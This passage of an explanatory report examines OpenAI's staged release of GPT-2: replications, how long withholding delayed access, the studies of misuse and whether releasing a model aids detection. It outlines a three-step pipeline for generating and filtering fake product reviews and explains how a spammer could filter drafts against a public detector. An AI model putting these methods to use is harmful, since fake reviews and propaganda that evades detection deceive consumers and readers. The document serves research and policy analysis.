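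They rebuilt OpenAI's dataset from the description in the GPT-2 paper. They collected links with more than three upvotes from an archive of Reddit posts, removed Wikipedia, kept only English text and discarded near-duplicates. They also removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent. They converted the text into tokens with the encoder OpenAI had released with its small models. They could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, but they published the result as OpenWebText, which gave other researchers a substitute for the dataset OpenAI was withholding.

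Gokaslan and Cohen estimated that training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They did not pay that amount, because Google provided the computing through the same program that helped Leahy. They added that slower methods would have cost much less.

By the students' own measurements, the Brown model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the test datasets. Unlike Leahy's first claims, these results were easy to check, because anyone could download the weights and repeat the tests. Similar perplexity suggests similar quality, but it does not show that readers would have found the text equally convincing. The sample the students published begins as an attack on recycling and ends with an advertisement for a recycling network.

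Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy. They reasoned that if two beginners could copy it, an "overwhelming number" of other people could too, so they saw little harm in publishing. They also hoped the model would help people counter synthetic text. Gokaslan, 23, and Cohen, 24, told the press they wanted to show that such work didn't require an elite laboratory, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

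They showed that rebuilding the model required little specialist experience. But calling them "two beginners" leaves out the help they had, which included two senior co-authors at Brown, another laboratory's working code and free computing worth tens of thousands of dollars. A spammer would also have had the code, but would probably have had to pay for the expertise and computing.

### What other developers did

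By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI did not name them, but it took their restraint as a sign that laboratories could coordinate. A company can also have commercial reasons for keeping a model private, and OpenAI described the conversations as awkward because they involved proprietary systems.

Other developers made a variety of choices that year:

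| Date in 2019 | Developer | Model | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, in sizes similar to GPT-2's | Smaller versions at first |
| August | AI21 Labs | HAIM | Only a version with 345 million parameters |
| August | NVIDIA | An 8.3-billion-parameter model of GPT-2's design | Code but no weights |
| August | Gokaslan and Cohen | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Weights and dataset |
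| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Weights |
| October | Google | T5, 11 billion parameters | Weights |

Some of these developers deliberately followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team gave selected researchers early access to its largest model and discussed the risks with OpenAI. Hugging Face released a chatbot but kept some of its language models private.

NVIDIA's decision is harder to interpret. The company trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. Shevlane points out that publishing the code was good for NVIDIA's business, because it encourages people to train language models on the company's chips.

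Salesforce, by contrast, considered the risks and published its model, CTRL, along with an analysis of its social effects. CTRL was easier to steer than GPT-2 because a user could start with a short code that specified a style, such as a news story or a review. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Salesforce decided to publish while trying out a review process based on the Partnership on AI's work on publication norms.

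AI21 Labs defended the size of its public model by pointing out that it matched the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. This was a modest form of coordination, since AI21 released nothing larger than what others had already released. But the same reasoning would have allowed it to publish a model four times larger once OpenGPT-2 came out, because a single release can loosen the standard for all developers who set their limits by what others have released.

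### How long did the delay last?

OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, but the public had to wait only until someone published a model that was about as good:

delay = the earlier of (OpenAI's release, first good public replication) − announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in mid-February and released the full model in early November. OpenGPT-2 appeared in the second half of August, so withholding GPT-2 delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months. If OpenGPT-2 was not good enough to count, the delay was about seven months, because CTRL was available in September. Either way, OpenAI's last two months of withholding delayed very little.

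Even six months may be an overestimate for some purposes, because OpenAI released weaker versions in the meantime. Someone who wanted to fool readers could use the 355-million-parameter model from May and the 774-million-parameter model from August. Cornell's researchers found the August model's text almost as credible as the full model's.

OpenAI shortened the delay by publishing the design, the data recipe and the encoder, all of which the Brown students used. It withheld the training code and some of the settings, and Leahy's poor results suggest that these omissions mattered. They stopped mattering when the Grover team published equivalent code, which helped the two students copy OpenAI's model even though the team was trying to be cautious with its own largest model.

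The announcement may have helped others rebuild GPT-2 as much as the paper did. Varshney, Keskar and Socher wrote in *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) that knowing something is possible often spurs innovation more than a detailed description of how to do it. Leahy and the Brown students set out to copy GPT-2 specifically, and the Brown students said they did so because OpenAI had not released it. They would have had no reason to copy it if OpenAI had published the weights in February, and they would not have known what to copy if OpenAI had said nothing, although Google and NVIDIA would probably have built larger models anyway.

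OpenAI could therefore have gained more time by keeping the whole project secret, at the expense of the public debate it wanted.

### Who had to wait?

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three levels by skill and resources. The least skilled are curious or ideologically motivated people who can do little more than type prompts into a finished program. Those in the middle can write software, such as a tool that fills websites with spam. The most capable are well-funded groups with long-term plans, often working for governments.

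Withholding the weights most affected people with the least technical skill, who needed somebody else to train the model and build a simple way to use it. A programmer named Adam King had built a website, Talk to Transformer, where anyone with a browser could use the GPT-2 models that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's release dates therefore largely determined how good a model these people could get.

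For the middle group, the delay depended mainly on access to computing power. Leahy and the Brown students, who had roughly this level of skill, could train a model of GPT-2's size because Google let them use its chips for free, and it didn't require much of an application from Leahy. A programmer planning a spam business could hardly have counted on the same free access, and would have had to pay perhaps $50,000 or wait.

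A government could easily afford that sum, so withholding the weights hardly delayed states. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, though it didn't say which versions they had used or why.

### Why one cautious developer isn't enough

Once several groups can build a model, the least cautious of them decides when the public gets it. If ten laboratories could each train a copy of GPT-2, and each independently had a 10% chance of concluding that it should publish, the chance that all ten would hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The model would probably become public, even though each laboratory had a 90% chance of keeping it private. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no group is reckless, because with enough groups judging the risk, one of them is likely to underestimate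 it.

Withholding is less likely to work as more people become able to build the model. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 59% with five laboratories and 4% with thirty. The 90% figure is invented, but the example shows why Gokaslan and Cohen's argument about the number of capable people was important. Each group can truthfully say that someone else would probably publish soon anyway, but if every group acts on that, the model comes out sooner than it otherwise would have.

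Varshney and two colleagues at Salesforce, all of whom had helped create CTRL, thought that AI researchers were unusually bad candidates for regulating themselves. They cited historians' work on nuclear physics, genetic engineering and flu research, where scientists often responded to danger by setting their own limits, which proved inadequate. People excited by their research are poorly placed to judge its risks.

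Varshney and colleagues argued that this momentum is stronger in AI because so many researchers are pursuing the same goal. Laboratories compete for the highest score on shared tests, whose public rankings often include human performance. When models began to beat people on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, researchers introduced a harder set called SuperGLUE, and the competition continued. Genetic engineers, by contrast, had a variety of aims and less reason to race one another. Varshney and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had only limited who could have the results and had not stopped research of this kind.

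Their argument explains why laboratories kept building larger models, but it explains less well which ones published them. A laboratory can top a ranking without releasing its model's weights, and in 2019 several did hold models back. Competition can even encourage secrecy, as it did with OpenAI's later products. Varshney and colleagues are more convincing on fine-tuning. Misusing nuclear technology requires a large, expensive facility, but someone with a published language model can adapt it cheaply, outside the control of whoever trained it.

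OpenAI's August claim that coordination was "difficult, but possible" looked less convincing once the Brown model appeared soon afterward. By November, Solaiman and colleagues emphasized the difficulty more. They had been "largely unable" to find out how far other groups had got with their replications, and before February they hadn't known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. They recommended better communication channels between laboratories.

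OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, and they communicated well, but the Brown students tried several times to reach the GPT-2 paper's authors with technical questions and failed. The students weren't asking whether they should publish, so a reply might not have changed anything, but OpenAI missed a chance to make its case to the people most likely to end the delay. By November it was in touch with both students, and it thanked them for comments on its report.

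### GPT-3 took longer to copy

OpenAI also withheld the weights of GPT-3 when it described the model's design and many of its settings in May 2020. This time, almost two years passed before outside researchers could obtain the weights of a model of similar size. The first was OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022.

The main reason was probably cost. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and training it cost millions of dollars. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded, wanted to build an open equivalent. It started writing code for the project in December 2020 and released a model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. The group based its settings on those OpenAI had published, because it couldn't afford to search for its own. The published method helped here too, but the group still needed computing power.

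Other companies were capable of building a model like GPT-3, but the public had to wait a long time for a company that could pay for one and also wanted to give it away. Meta had plenty of computing power, and its engineers' log of the OPT project covers only about eleven weeks. Google had trained more capable models by then but kept them private. Iulia Turc, a former engineer at Google Research, has said that ethical concerns were the most important reason.

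OpenAI's secrecy helped make others want to release their own models. Meta complained that restricted access had made it harder to study problems such as bias and toxic language. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its own large model, BLOOM, in 2022 for much the same reason. Withholding a model gains time, but it also frustrates people who may eventually find the money to build and release an equivalent.

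### What rebuilding costs now

The price of training a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen sharply. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who publishes simple programs for training language models, calculates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, using 32 of Google's chips for a week at $8 per chip per hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Brown students' copy cost slightly more.

| Date | Result | Approximate cost |
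|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI trains the full GPT-2 | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | $50,000 |
| May 2024 | Karpathy's llm.c program reproduces the smallest GPT-2 | $20 |
| October 2025 | His nanochat program slightly outperforms the full GPT-2 | $290 |
| January 2026 | An improved nanochat does so in about three hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | A further improved version takes about two hours | $48 |

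The May 2024 and October 2025 figures come from Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* and *nanochat*. The October cost is for twelve hours at $24 an hour, and the March cost assumes the same hourly rate. The nanochat models use newer data and methods than GPT-2, so they are not exact copies. From 2026 they are compared with GPT-2 by their average score across 22 tests, so they might still be worse at some kinds of writing. Even so, a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years means withholding a model can't keep a given level of ability scarce for long.

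Developers now withhold much more capable models, which remain expensive to train, so the cost of copying GPT-2 is a poor guide to how soon others will match them. A better guide is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. On an index that combines many tests, the gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and its *Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly since October 2025.

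An average lag across many tests can hide longer lags on some of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. For a developer worried about one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, the lag on that ability matters more than the average.

Four months is shorter than the six that withholding GPT-2 gained, but the two figures measure different things. The Brown students were copying a particular model, while developers of open models in 2026 mostly train their own, sometimes with the help of distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Selling access to a model gives rivals output to train on, which a laboratory can prevent by keeping the model entirely to itself. Epoch dates models by their public release, so any months a laboratory holds back a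 finished model must be added to the measured lag.

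## Was GPT-2 misused, and what did the studies of misuse find?

OpenAI found no strong evidence in 2019 that anyone was misusing GPT-2. In tests of possible misuses, readers believed many of its news stories and could barely tell its product reviews from real ones, but one group of researchers found that its stories didn't change people's political opinions. Withholding the model was useful only if somebody would otherwise have done harm with it, and judging that depends on what these studies measured and how hard anyone looked for real cases of misuse.

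### Hand-picked news stories

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of the advocacy group Politiwatch, imagined a propagandist who writes the false opening of a news story and leaves the rest to GPT-2. They described their first test in Foreign Affairs, in an article that Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave the 355-million-parameter model the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. About 500 people read the two real paragraphs, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real article.

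Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible. For the synthetic versions, the share ranged from 58% to 72%. OpenAI quoted only the 72% when it summarized the study in August, though it said the figure came from "one cohort". A fairer figure is the roughly 66% that Solaiman and colleagues report for this model's hand-picked stories.

Even 66% is surprisingly high, given how bad the stories were. The *Appendix* (2020) to a later paper on the research reprints them. One story names a real congressman as chair of a committee that does not exist, and has Kim Jong Un looking forward to "comprehensive sports management restoration". Another says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim's father. The researchers wrote that they had filtered out stories with obvious errors like these, but both were among the three that people read.

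The method probably raised the credibility scores. Every synthetic story began with two paragraphs of genuine reporting, and readers could choose "somewhat credible" as well as "very credible". The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and some may have skimmed the stories, though people skim real news too. About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and the figure for the least credible synthetic story was statistically indistinguishable.

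Kreps and McCain repeated the test with the two larger models. About 75% of readers found those stories credible, statistically similar to the share for the real article, and one story from the 774-million-parameter model did better than the real article. But the researchers ran the surveys on different dates and in some cases gave the larger models only one sentence of the Times article, so the results are not a clean comparison of the models.

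### The automated test

Hand-picked stories show what a propagandist could get from GPT-2 by choosing its best work, but not what a spammer would get by publishing everything it wrote. A second study, in an appendix to Solaiman and colleagues' report dated October 2019, used unselected stories. OpenAI generated 300 with each model from the first sentence of the same Times article, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity on scales from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to a score from 1 to 10.

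| | Hand-picked stories | Automated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Best 3 or 4 of about 20 | None |
| Measure | Share of readers who found the story credible | Average credibility score out of 10 |
| 355 million parameters | About 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | About 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | About 75% | 6.91 |
| Real Times article | 83% in the first survey | No score reported |

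The gap between the 355-million and 774-million models was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The gap between the 774-million model and the full one was only 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant. A gap of that size would result if about one reader in five raised one of the three ratings by one step.

In November, OpenAI wrote that this small difference made it "more inclined to release" the full model. This reasoning was sensible because the 774-million-parameter model was already public, so what mattered was how much risk the full model would add. But the test was too narrow to measure that added risk.

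The main weakness is that all 900 stories started from the same sentence, about a North Korean ship. Having hundreds of readers makes the results more reliable for that subject but doesn't show whether they hold for others. North Korea gets a lot of news coverage, and diplomatic reports tend to follow a formula, so the smaller model may have nearly matched the full one on this subject. The full model might have had a larger advantage on a local election or a medical rumor.

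The gap was not statistically significant, but it may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. The averages also don't fully show the difference at the top of the scale, where 38 of the 200 readers gave the full model's story a 9 or a 10, compared with 28 for the 774-million-parameter model. That difference could also be due to chance, but Solaiman and colleagues took it to mean that the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best output. This is the output that matters most to a propagandist who discards bad drafts.

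The test therefore supports only the conclusion that the full model would not have made mass-produced news on this subject much more believable. It provides little evidence about fine-tuned models or other kinds of writing. A better argument for release was that other developers had already published comparable models. The test found a much larger jump in credibility between the 355-million and 774-million models, but OpenAI had released the 774-million model two months before the date on the results.

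The readers' comments may be more informative than the scores. One noticed that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Others called stories from the same model "very well researched" or praised their sources. Many could not follow the logic and some suspected fake news, but none suggested a machine had written the text. Readers who spotted errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

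### Did the stories change anyone's mind?

*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported a further experiment, on persuasion. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, which had given the researchers early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, though Kreps paid for the research herself.

This time, Kreps and colleagues had GPT-2 continue articles about immigration from the Huffington Post, Fox News and the Associated Press. Participants read an original article, a synthetic version, or a synthetic version with a notice that AI had been involved. Democrats found the original Huffington Post story most credible and Republicans preferred the one from Fox News, even though the researchers had not named the outlets. The notice lowered both groups' trust in the synthetic Huffington Post story, but it did not affect Democrats' opinion of the synthetic Fox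 News story, which they already distrusted.

None of the stories changed people's attitudes toward immigration. This is the most reassuring result in the research on GPT-2, since a propagandist gains little from a believable article that changes no one's opinion. However, many Americans had already made up their minds about immigration, and one article is much less persuasive than months of repetition. A false story about an unfamiliar candidate might have had more effect.

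In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain also warned against taking too much comfort from the result. They pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread disinformation around the 2016 US election, had aimed to harden existing attitudes rather than change them. A propagandist could also publish so much noise that people stop listening to the news. Both dangers are plausible, but these experiments didn't measure either.

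### Extremist propaganda

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute considered the case of a user who already has an ideology and wants more material. In their report, another appendix to Solaiman and colleagues, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each of four collections of text: manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, anarchist writings, and Marxist-Leninist works by authors such as Lenin and Mao.

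They then gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and let it continue. They fed the last sentence of each continuation back in three times to get a longer passage, and collected about 50 passages from each copy.

The researchers used vocabulary as a proxy for ideology, which they could not measure directly. They looked for words that were common in one copy's output but rare in the others', and found that each copy had picked up the characteristic terms of its source. They also used software to sort the passages into four groups by wording, and the groups largely matched the four ideologies. A second sorting method worked less well and produced no topic that was obviously right-wing extremism.

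These measures show that GPT-2 could learn to sound like a movement, but not that it could argue consistently for the movement's views. For example, the copy trained on white supremacist writing produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers traced this to a manifesto that set out its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them, so GPT-2 had learned both sides.

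Newhouse and his colleagues also had not tested the passages on readers, so nobody knew whether they would persuade a potential recruit or even hold his attention. They planned a survey to see whether experts and ordinary people could tell the synthetic propaganda from the real thing, but had not yet carried it out. They also did not report how much of the output copied the manifestos word for word. Such copying is a risk when a model trains repeatedly on a small collection of texts.

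Still, the researchers argued that extremists often just want to swamp a comment section, so the content may hardly matter if it roughly answers the original post and fits their ideology. GPT-2 was probably good enough for that. The study is decent evidence that a group with some technical skill could have automated its trolling, but weak evidence that doing so would have won any converts.

### Fake reviews

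Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) tested a more mundane fraud in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*. A dishonest seller wants hundreds of different reviews that all praise a product, or all attack a competitor's. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on millions of Amazon reviews, which took two weeks on a machine with one graphics processor, and another on Yelp reviews, which took five days. OpenAI had withheld its training code, so they used a substitute that a programmer had posted online.

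The process was simple:

1. The attacker copies a real review with the desired opinion and gives it to GPT-2 as a prompt.
2. GPT-2 writes many new reviews.
3. A second program, based on Google's BERT, judges whether each review is positive or negative and discards those with the wrong opinion.

The last step was necessary because only about two-thirds of the fine-tuned model's reviews kept the opinion of the original. But discarding the rest takes an attacker almost no effort.

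Eighty volunteers rated the reviews for fluency on a five-point scale. The fake Amazon reviews scored 3.23 and the real ones 2.95, while the fake Yelp reviews scored 3.30 and the real ones 3.49. When asked to pick the one real review from a group of four, the volunteers succeeded 25.9% of the time for Amazon and 28.3% for Yelp, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The researchers made the task harder by showing only the first three sentences of each review, which left little room for GPT-2's text to become incoherent. About half the volunteers were not native English speakers, but the native speakers did only slightly better, at 28.6% and 30%. Software did better than people, but Adelani and colleagues found that the best combination of detectors still had an error rate of 22.5%.

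Of these studies, this one comes closest to a practical crime. Real reviews are often only a few sentences long, and a seller only needs to change which product readers buy, not their politics. The study also used the small model that OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February. Fine-tuning and a filter made up for the model's size, so withholding the larger versions offered little protection against this kind of fraud.

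### Bias without a malicious user

GPT-2 could also cause unintended harm. OpenAI had worried in February about biased text. Solaiman and colleagues tested for it by giving the two largest models short openings and sorting at least 100 continuations of each by hand. The models usually described "the criminal" as a man. They tended to describe male victims as shot or beaten and female victims as sexually assaulted. They most often described police suspects as black or white, and they strongly associated God with Christianity.

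These tests were preliminary, and OpenAI acknowledged that a different opening might have given different results. Some of the patterns resemble crime statistics as well as stereotypes. The two models showed no statistically significant differences in gender, racial or religious bias, so the tests gave OpenAI no particular reason to keep withholding the larger one. The models did differ somewhat in how they handled other languages. Given a Bangla sentence about eating two bananas a day, the full model was more likely to continue in Bangla or a related language, but often in characters that didn't form words.

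### Looking for misuse

The experiments showed what people could do with GPT-2. To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It expected to learn something about amateurs and ordinary programmers this way, but had much less hope of observing governments.

Solaiman and colleagues found people on the forums talking about misusing GPT-2, but only a few explicit plans. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the talk, which had died down by mid-May. In November some people were still discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that anybody was writing the code. It concluded that the threat from less capable groups was less immediate than it had thought.

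One reason was that people still had to supervise GPT-2 closely to get a steady supply of convincing messages from it. OpenAI worried that somebody would eventually build a simple tool that let unskilled people produce synthetic text in bulk, as had happened with deepfake videos. Programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, where many malicious groups organize, though these connections also had harmless uses.

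OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but how much that means depends on how likely it was to notice any. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI initially saw a 50% chance that amateurs were running a GPT-2 spam campaign, and also a 50% chance that a government was using GPT-2 for propaganda. If its monitoring would catch the amateurs 80% of the time but the government only 5% of the time, finding nothing should lower the first probability to about 17% and the second only to about 49%.

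OpenAI's search therefore provided useful evidence about careless amateurs but almost none about governments, as OpenAI more or less admitted. It was also unlikely to catch a competent spammer. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could run GPT-2 on a private computer without OpenAI knowing, and people were less likely to recognize the text as synthetic if it was good. The search also came too early to provide much evidence about the larger models. By November, the 774-million-parameter model had been public for less than three months, and the full GPT-2 had not yet been released.

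Surya Dantuluri, a programmer, claims to have run the kind of operation OpenAI was looking for. In *NotRealNews.net*, he says he fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on hundreds of thousands of news articles and used it to fill a network of fake news sites. He ran the model through eight accounts on Google's free computing service and hosted the sites on four Raspberry Pis, which are tiny, cheap computers. He says the sites received 12 million impressions on Facebook, Reddit and Hacker News over seven months. He presents the project as a test of whether a small model could spread fake news cheaply, and says he later had the pages removed from search results over safety concerns.

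No one has independently confirmed his figures, and an impression means only that a link appeared on somebody's screen. But his account of how the stories spread is believable. He says people shared articles about local politics because they liked the headline and the picture, and that very few read to the end. If he is right, most readers stopped before they could notice that GPT-2's text became less coherent as it went on, so this flaw was much less of an obstacle to fake news than it seemed in 2019.

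### What happened with later models

OpenAI learned much more about misuse after it stopped releasing model weights. Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, so the company could see what they asked for. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, but it also found problems it had planned for much less, such as spam for dubious medical products and people using the model to act out racist fantasies.

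This suggests that OpenAI's fears in 2019 were reasonable, but that it focused too much on state propaganda and too little on commercial misuse. The 2022 account may have missed some state propaganda, though, because a government that wanted to hide such work would have had good reason to run its own model rather than use an American company's servers.

By 2025, people had used OpenAI's models for versions of all four misuses on its February 2019 list. OpenAI's threat reports that year described a Chinese operation that placed articles critical of the United States in Latin American news outlets, networks that wrote fake social media comments, fraudsters who invented job applicants, and criminals who used ChatGPT for scams and phishing. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Most used AI to do familiar things faster, which matches OpenAI's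 original worry about cost and volume. Many of the influence operations had attracted little genuine attention.

AI's ability to persuade has changed more. In the Cornell experiments, GPT-2's stories did not shift opinions on immigration. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The paper is a preprint, and it measures what AI can do under test conditions, not what propagandists have achieved with it. But a campaign that used such a system could change people's views or actions, while GPT-2's users could have expected only to be believed.

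## Does releasing a text generator help people detect its output?

Tests from 2019 indicate that a large supply of a model's output was very useful for building a detector, but that the model's weights mattered much less and publishing them also made evasion easier. This is weaker support for release than several researchers claimed that year. They argued that publishing GPT-2 would make people safer because the best tool for recognizing a model's text is the model itself. By that argument, withholding GPT-2 left the people OpenAI wanted to protect less able to detect its text.

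### Grover and the case for release

The argument that releasing a text generator helps people detect its output came mainly from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), who built the fake-news generator Grover. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they set out to study an attack before anyone carried it out, as computer-security researchers often do. Grover shares GPT-2's design, but the team trained it on 120GB of news articles from 5,000 websites. A user can specify a headline, a publication, a date and an author, and Grover writes an article to match.

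Researchers had the text generator Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda sites. Paid readers rated the new versions 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals. But Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than real articles.

The team then turned Grover into a detector by fine-tuning a slightly earlier copy of the model on 5,000 of Grover's articles and 5,000 human ones. The detector correctly labeled 92% of articles it had not seen, compared with 73% for the best detector based on another model and 50% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should release strong generators, because otherwise "there will be little recourse" against people who build their own.

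In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave three reasons for releasing the text generator. He thought the immediate danger was small, because software could easily spot Grover's long articles and a propagandist would need a lot of human labor to keep them on message. He also thought a serious adversary would train a larger model anyway, since the largest Grover had cost only about $35,000. Finally, he argued that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. He considered letting them use the model through an interface that hid the weights, but he expected this either to fail to stop misuse or to hinder defensive research.

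In practice Zellers's team was more cautious than this suggests. It published the code and the smaller models, but at first gave the largest model only to research teams that applied, and more than 30 received it. It released that model publicly some months later, after other developers had released comparable ones. Zellers admitted that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules by itself. Grover's release therefore resembled OpenAI's partnership scheme, which had four partners, but gave more groups access.

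Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's decision to withhold the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. When he and his colleagues published their copy, they cited Grover's results and called its release "a reasonable first step" toward countering abuse.

### What evaders gain

Releasing a model also helps people who want to avoid detection. They can fine-tune it until its text no longer resembles the examples that detectors learned from, or try different sampling methods. If the detector is public too, they can check their text against it before posting it. OpenAI conceded this when it published its own detector in November. Solaiman and colleagues agreed with the Grover team that release had defensive benefits, but replied that it "enables misuse itself" and that the defenses could be breached.

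A spammer can easily check his posts against a public detector before publishing them. Suppose the detector catches 95% of synthetic posts, and each new draft has the same independent chance of slipping past. If he discards every draft it flags, he will need an average of 20 drafts for each post that gets through, or 1,000 if the detector catches 99.9%. Generating 20 drafts with GPT-2 costs almost nothing, so a public detector would have to be extremely accurate to slow him down much. A secret detector avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot use it or check how well it works.

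Whether release helps more than it hurts therefore depends on how much better a defender does with the weights than without them.

### Three kinds of detector

Solaiman and colleagues sort detectors into three types.

- A simple classifier learns which words and pairs of words are more common in synthetic text than in human text. Its builder needs labeled examples of both.
- A probability test runs a passage through a language model and calculates how probable the model makes it. If the result is closer to the average for synthetic text than to the average for human text, the test labels the passage synthetic. The language model needs no further training.
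- A fine-tuned detector starts with a large language model that has already learned a lot about language, and trains it further to tell the two kinds of text apart.

OpenAI tried all three on GPT-2, using human-written documents from WebText for comparison. Half the passages in each test were synthetic. The table also includes Grover's result, which is not exactly comparable because it comes from a test on news articles.

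| Detector | What its builder needs | Accuracy on text from the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | Sample texts | 74%, or 93% if the generator used top-k sampling |
| Probability test with the full GPT-2 | The generator's weights | 83% to 85%, with top-k sampling |
| Fine-tuned Grover | The generator's weights and sample texts | 92%, on Grover's own articles |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Sample texts and an unrelated public model | About 95% |

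The word-frequency classifier was more accurate on text from smaller models. When GPT-2 drew from its full list of words, accuracy fell from 88% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest. With top-k sampling at k = 40, it fell only from 97% to 93%. For the largest model, the sampling method changed accuracy by 19 points, more than the 14-point difference between the smallest and largest models when they drew from the full list.

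The probability test gives the least support to the argument for release. It used the full GPT-2's weights, which OpenAI was withholding, and still did worse than a program that counted words. Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Real or Fake*, got an even worse result at Facebook. They scored passages with another model that had the same design and training data as the generator. It was right 57% of the time on books and about 51% on news and Wikipedia, barely better than guessing. A detector trained on examples reached 92% on books, 88% on news and 76% on Wikipedia. The task was hard because each passage contained at most 40 synthetic tokens after a longer stretch of human writing.

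A generator's weights alone are therefore not much use for detecting its output. The defender also needs examples of that output, and with enough of them may be able to build a detector from a different model.

### Is the generator its own best detector?

Grover's lead over other detectors was partly an effect of size. The 92% came from a version with 1.5 billion parameters, while the 73% came from Google's BERT, in a version with only 340 million. Zellers and colleagues also tested detectors of similar sizes against the largest Grover's articles:

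| Detector | About 350 million parameters | About 120 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 80.8% | 70.1% |
| BERT | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 | 70.1% | 66.2% |

More than half of Grover's 19-point lead disappears when the detectors are about the same size. Grover still comes first, probably more because it was trained on the same kind of text as the generator than because it shares the generator's design. GPT-2 has the same design as Grover and differs mainly in its training data, which came from across the web, not just from news. Yet it did worse than BERT, which has a different design but had been adapted to news.

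Bakhtin and colleagues similarly found that a detector's accuracy fell by six or seven percentage points when they tested it on a generator with an unfamiliar design, and by more when the generator was trained on unfamiliar text. For example, a detector trained on books was right only 59% of the time on Wikipedia articles, compared with 76% for one trained on Wikipedia. Training a single detector on books, news and Wikipedia together solved most of the problem. So a defender who knows roughly what kind of text a generator was trained on can detect its output fairly well without a copy of the generator.

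Zellers and colleagues had a plausible explanation for why a generator should be good at detecting its own output. Nucleus sampling excludes the least likely words at every step, while people occasionally use them. If the cutoff is at 96% and human writing falls inside it 96% of the time, the chance that a person writes n words that all fall inside it is 0.96ⁿ, or about 1.7% for 100 words. A passage of that length with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious, and the generator is the best model for checking because its own word probabilities determined the cutoff.

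Drawing from the full list of words avoids the trace left by a cutoff but leaves a different one. A language model learns only from human text, so when it continues its own writing, small oddities accumulate and the text becomes less like human writing. Grover's articles were hardest to detect with a cutoff somewhere between 92% and 98%.

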